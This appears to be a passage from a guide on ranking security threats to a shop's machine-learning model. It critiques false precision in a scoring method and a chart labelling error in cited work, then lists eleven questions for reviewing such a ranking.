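FRAME scored two attacks on the shop's model at 2.737 and 2.682, a difference of 2 per cent. This is false precision, because the questionnaire answers and published success rates behind the scores are too rough to support a difference that small. Shapira and colleagues' results also contain a labelling error. Their chart gives the top score of 5.984 to a slowdown attack, but their text gives it to an evasion attack. The text is probably right, because a later chart, drawn after the shop's model was given a defence against evasion, is consistent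 with it.

### A checklist for reviewing a ranking

A reviewer can put these questions to the team that wrote the ranking:

1. Who is each attacker, and what can they see and change?
2. What evidence supports each attempt rate? If it is a guess, does the team give a range?
3. Did the team measure the success rate on its own model? For membership inference, what were the false-positive rate and the prior?
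4. Would the attacker really have the records, computing power and number of queries that the attack needs?
5. What counts as one unit of harm, and who suffers it?
6. How long would the attack go unnoticed, and which check would reveal it?
7. Does any difficulty or loss enter the calculation twice?
8. At what trade-off weight does the order flip, and who chose the weight that the team used?
9. Which single input could reverse the order within its plausible range, and what would it cost to measure?
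10. Would the proposed defence cause more harm than it prevents?
11. Can somebody outside the team get the same order from the written inputs?
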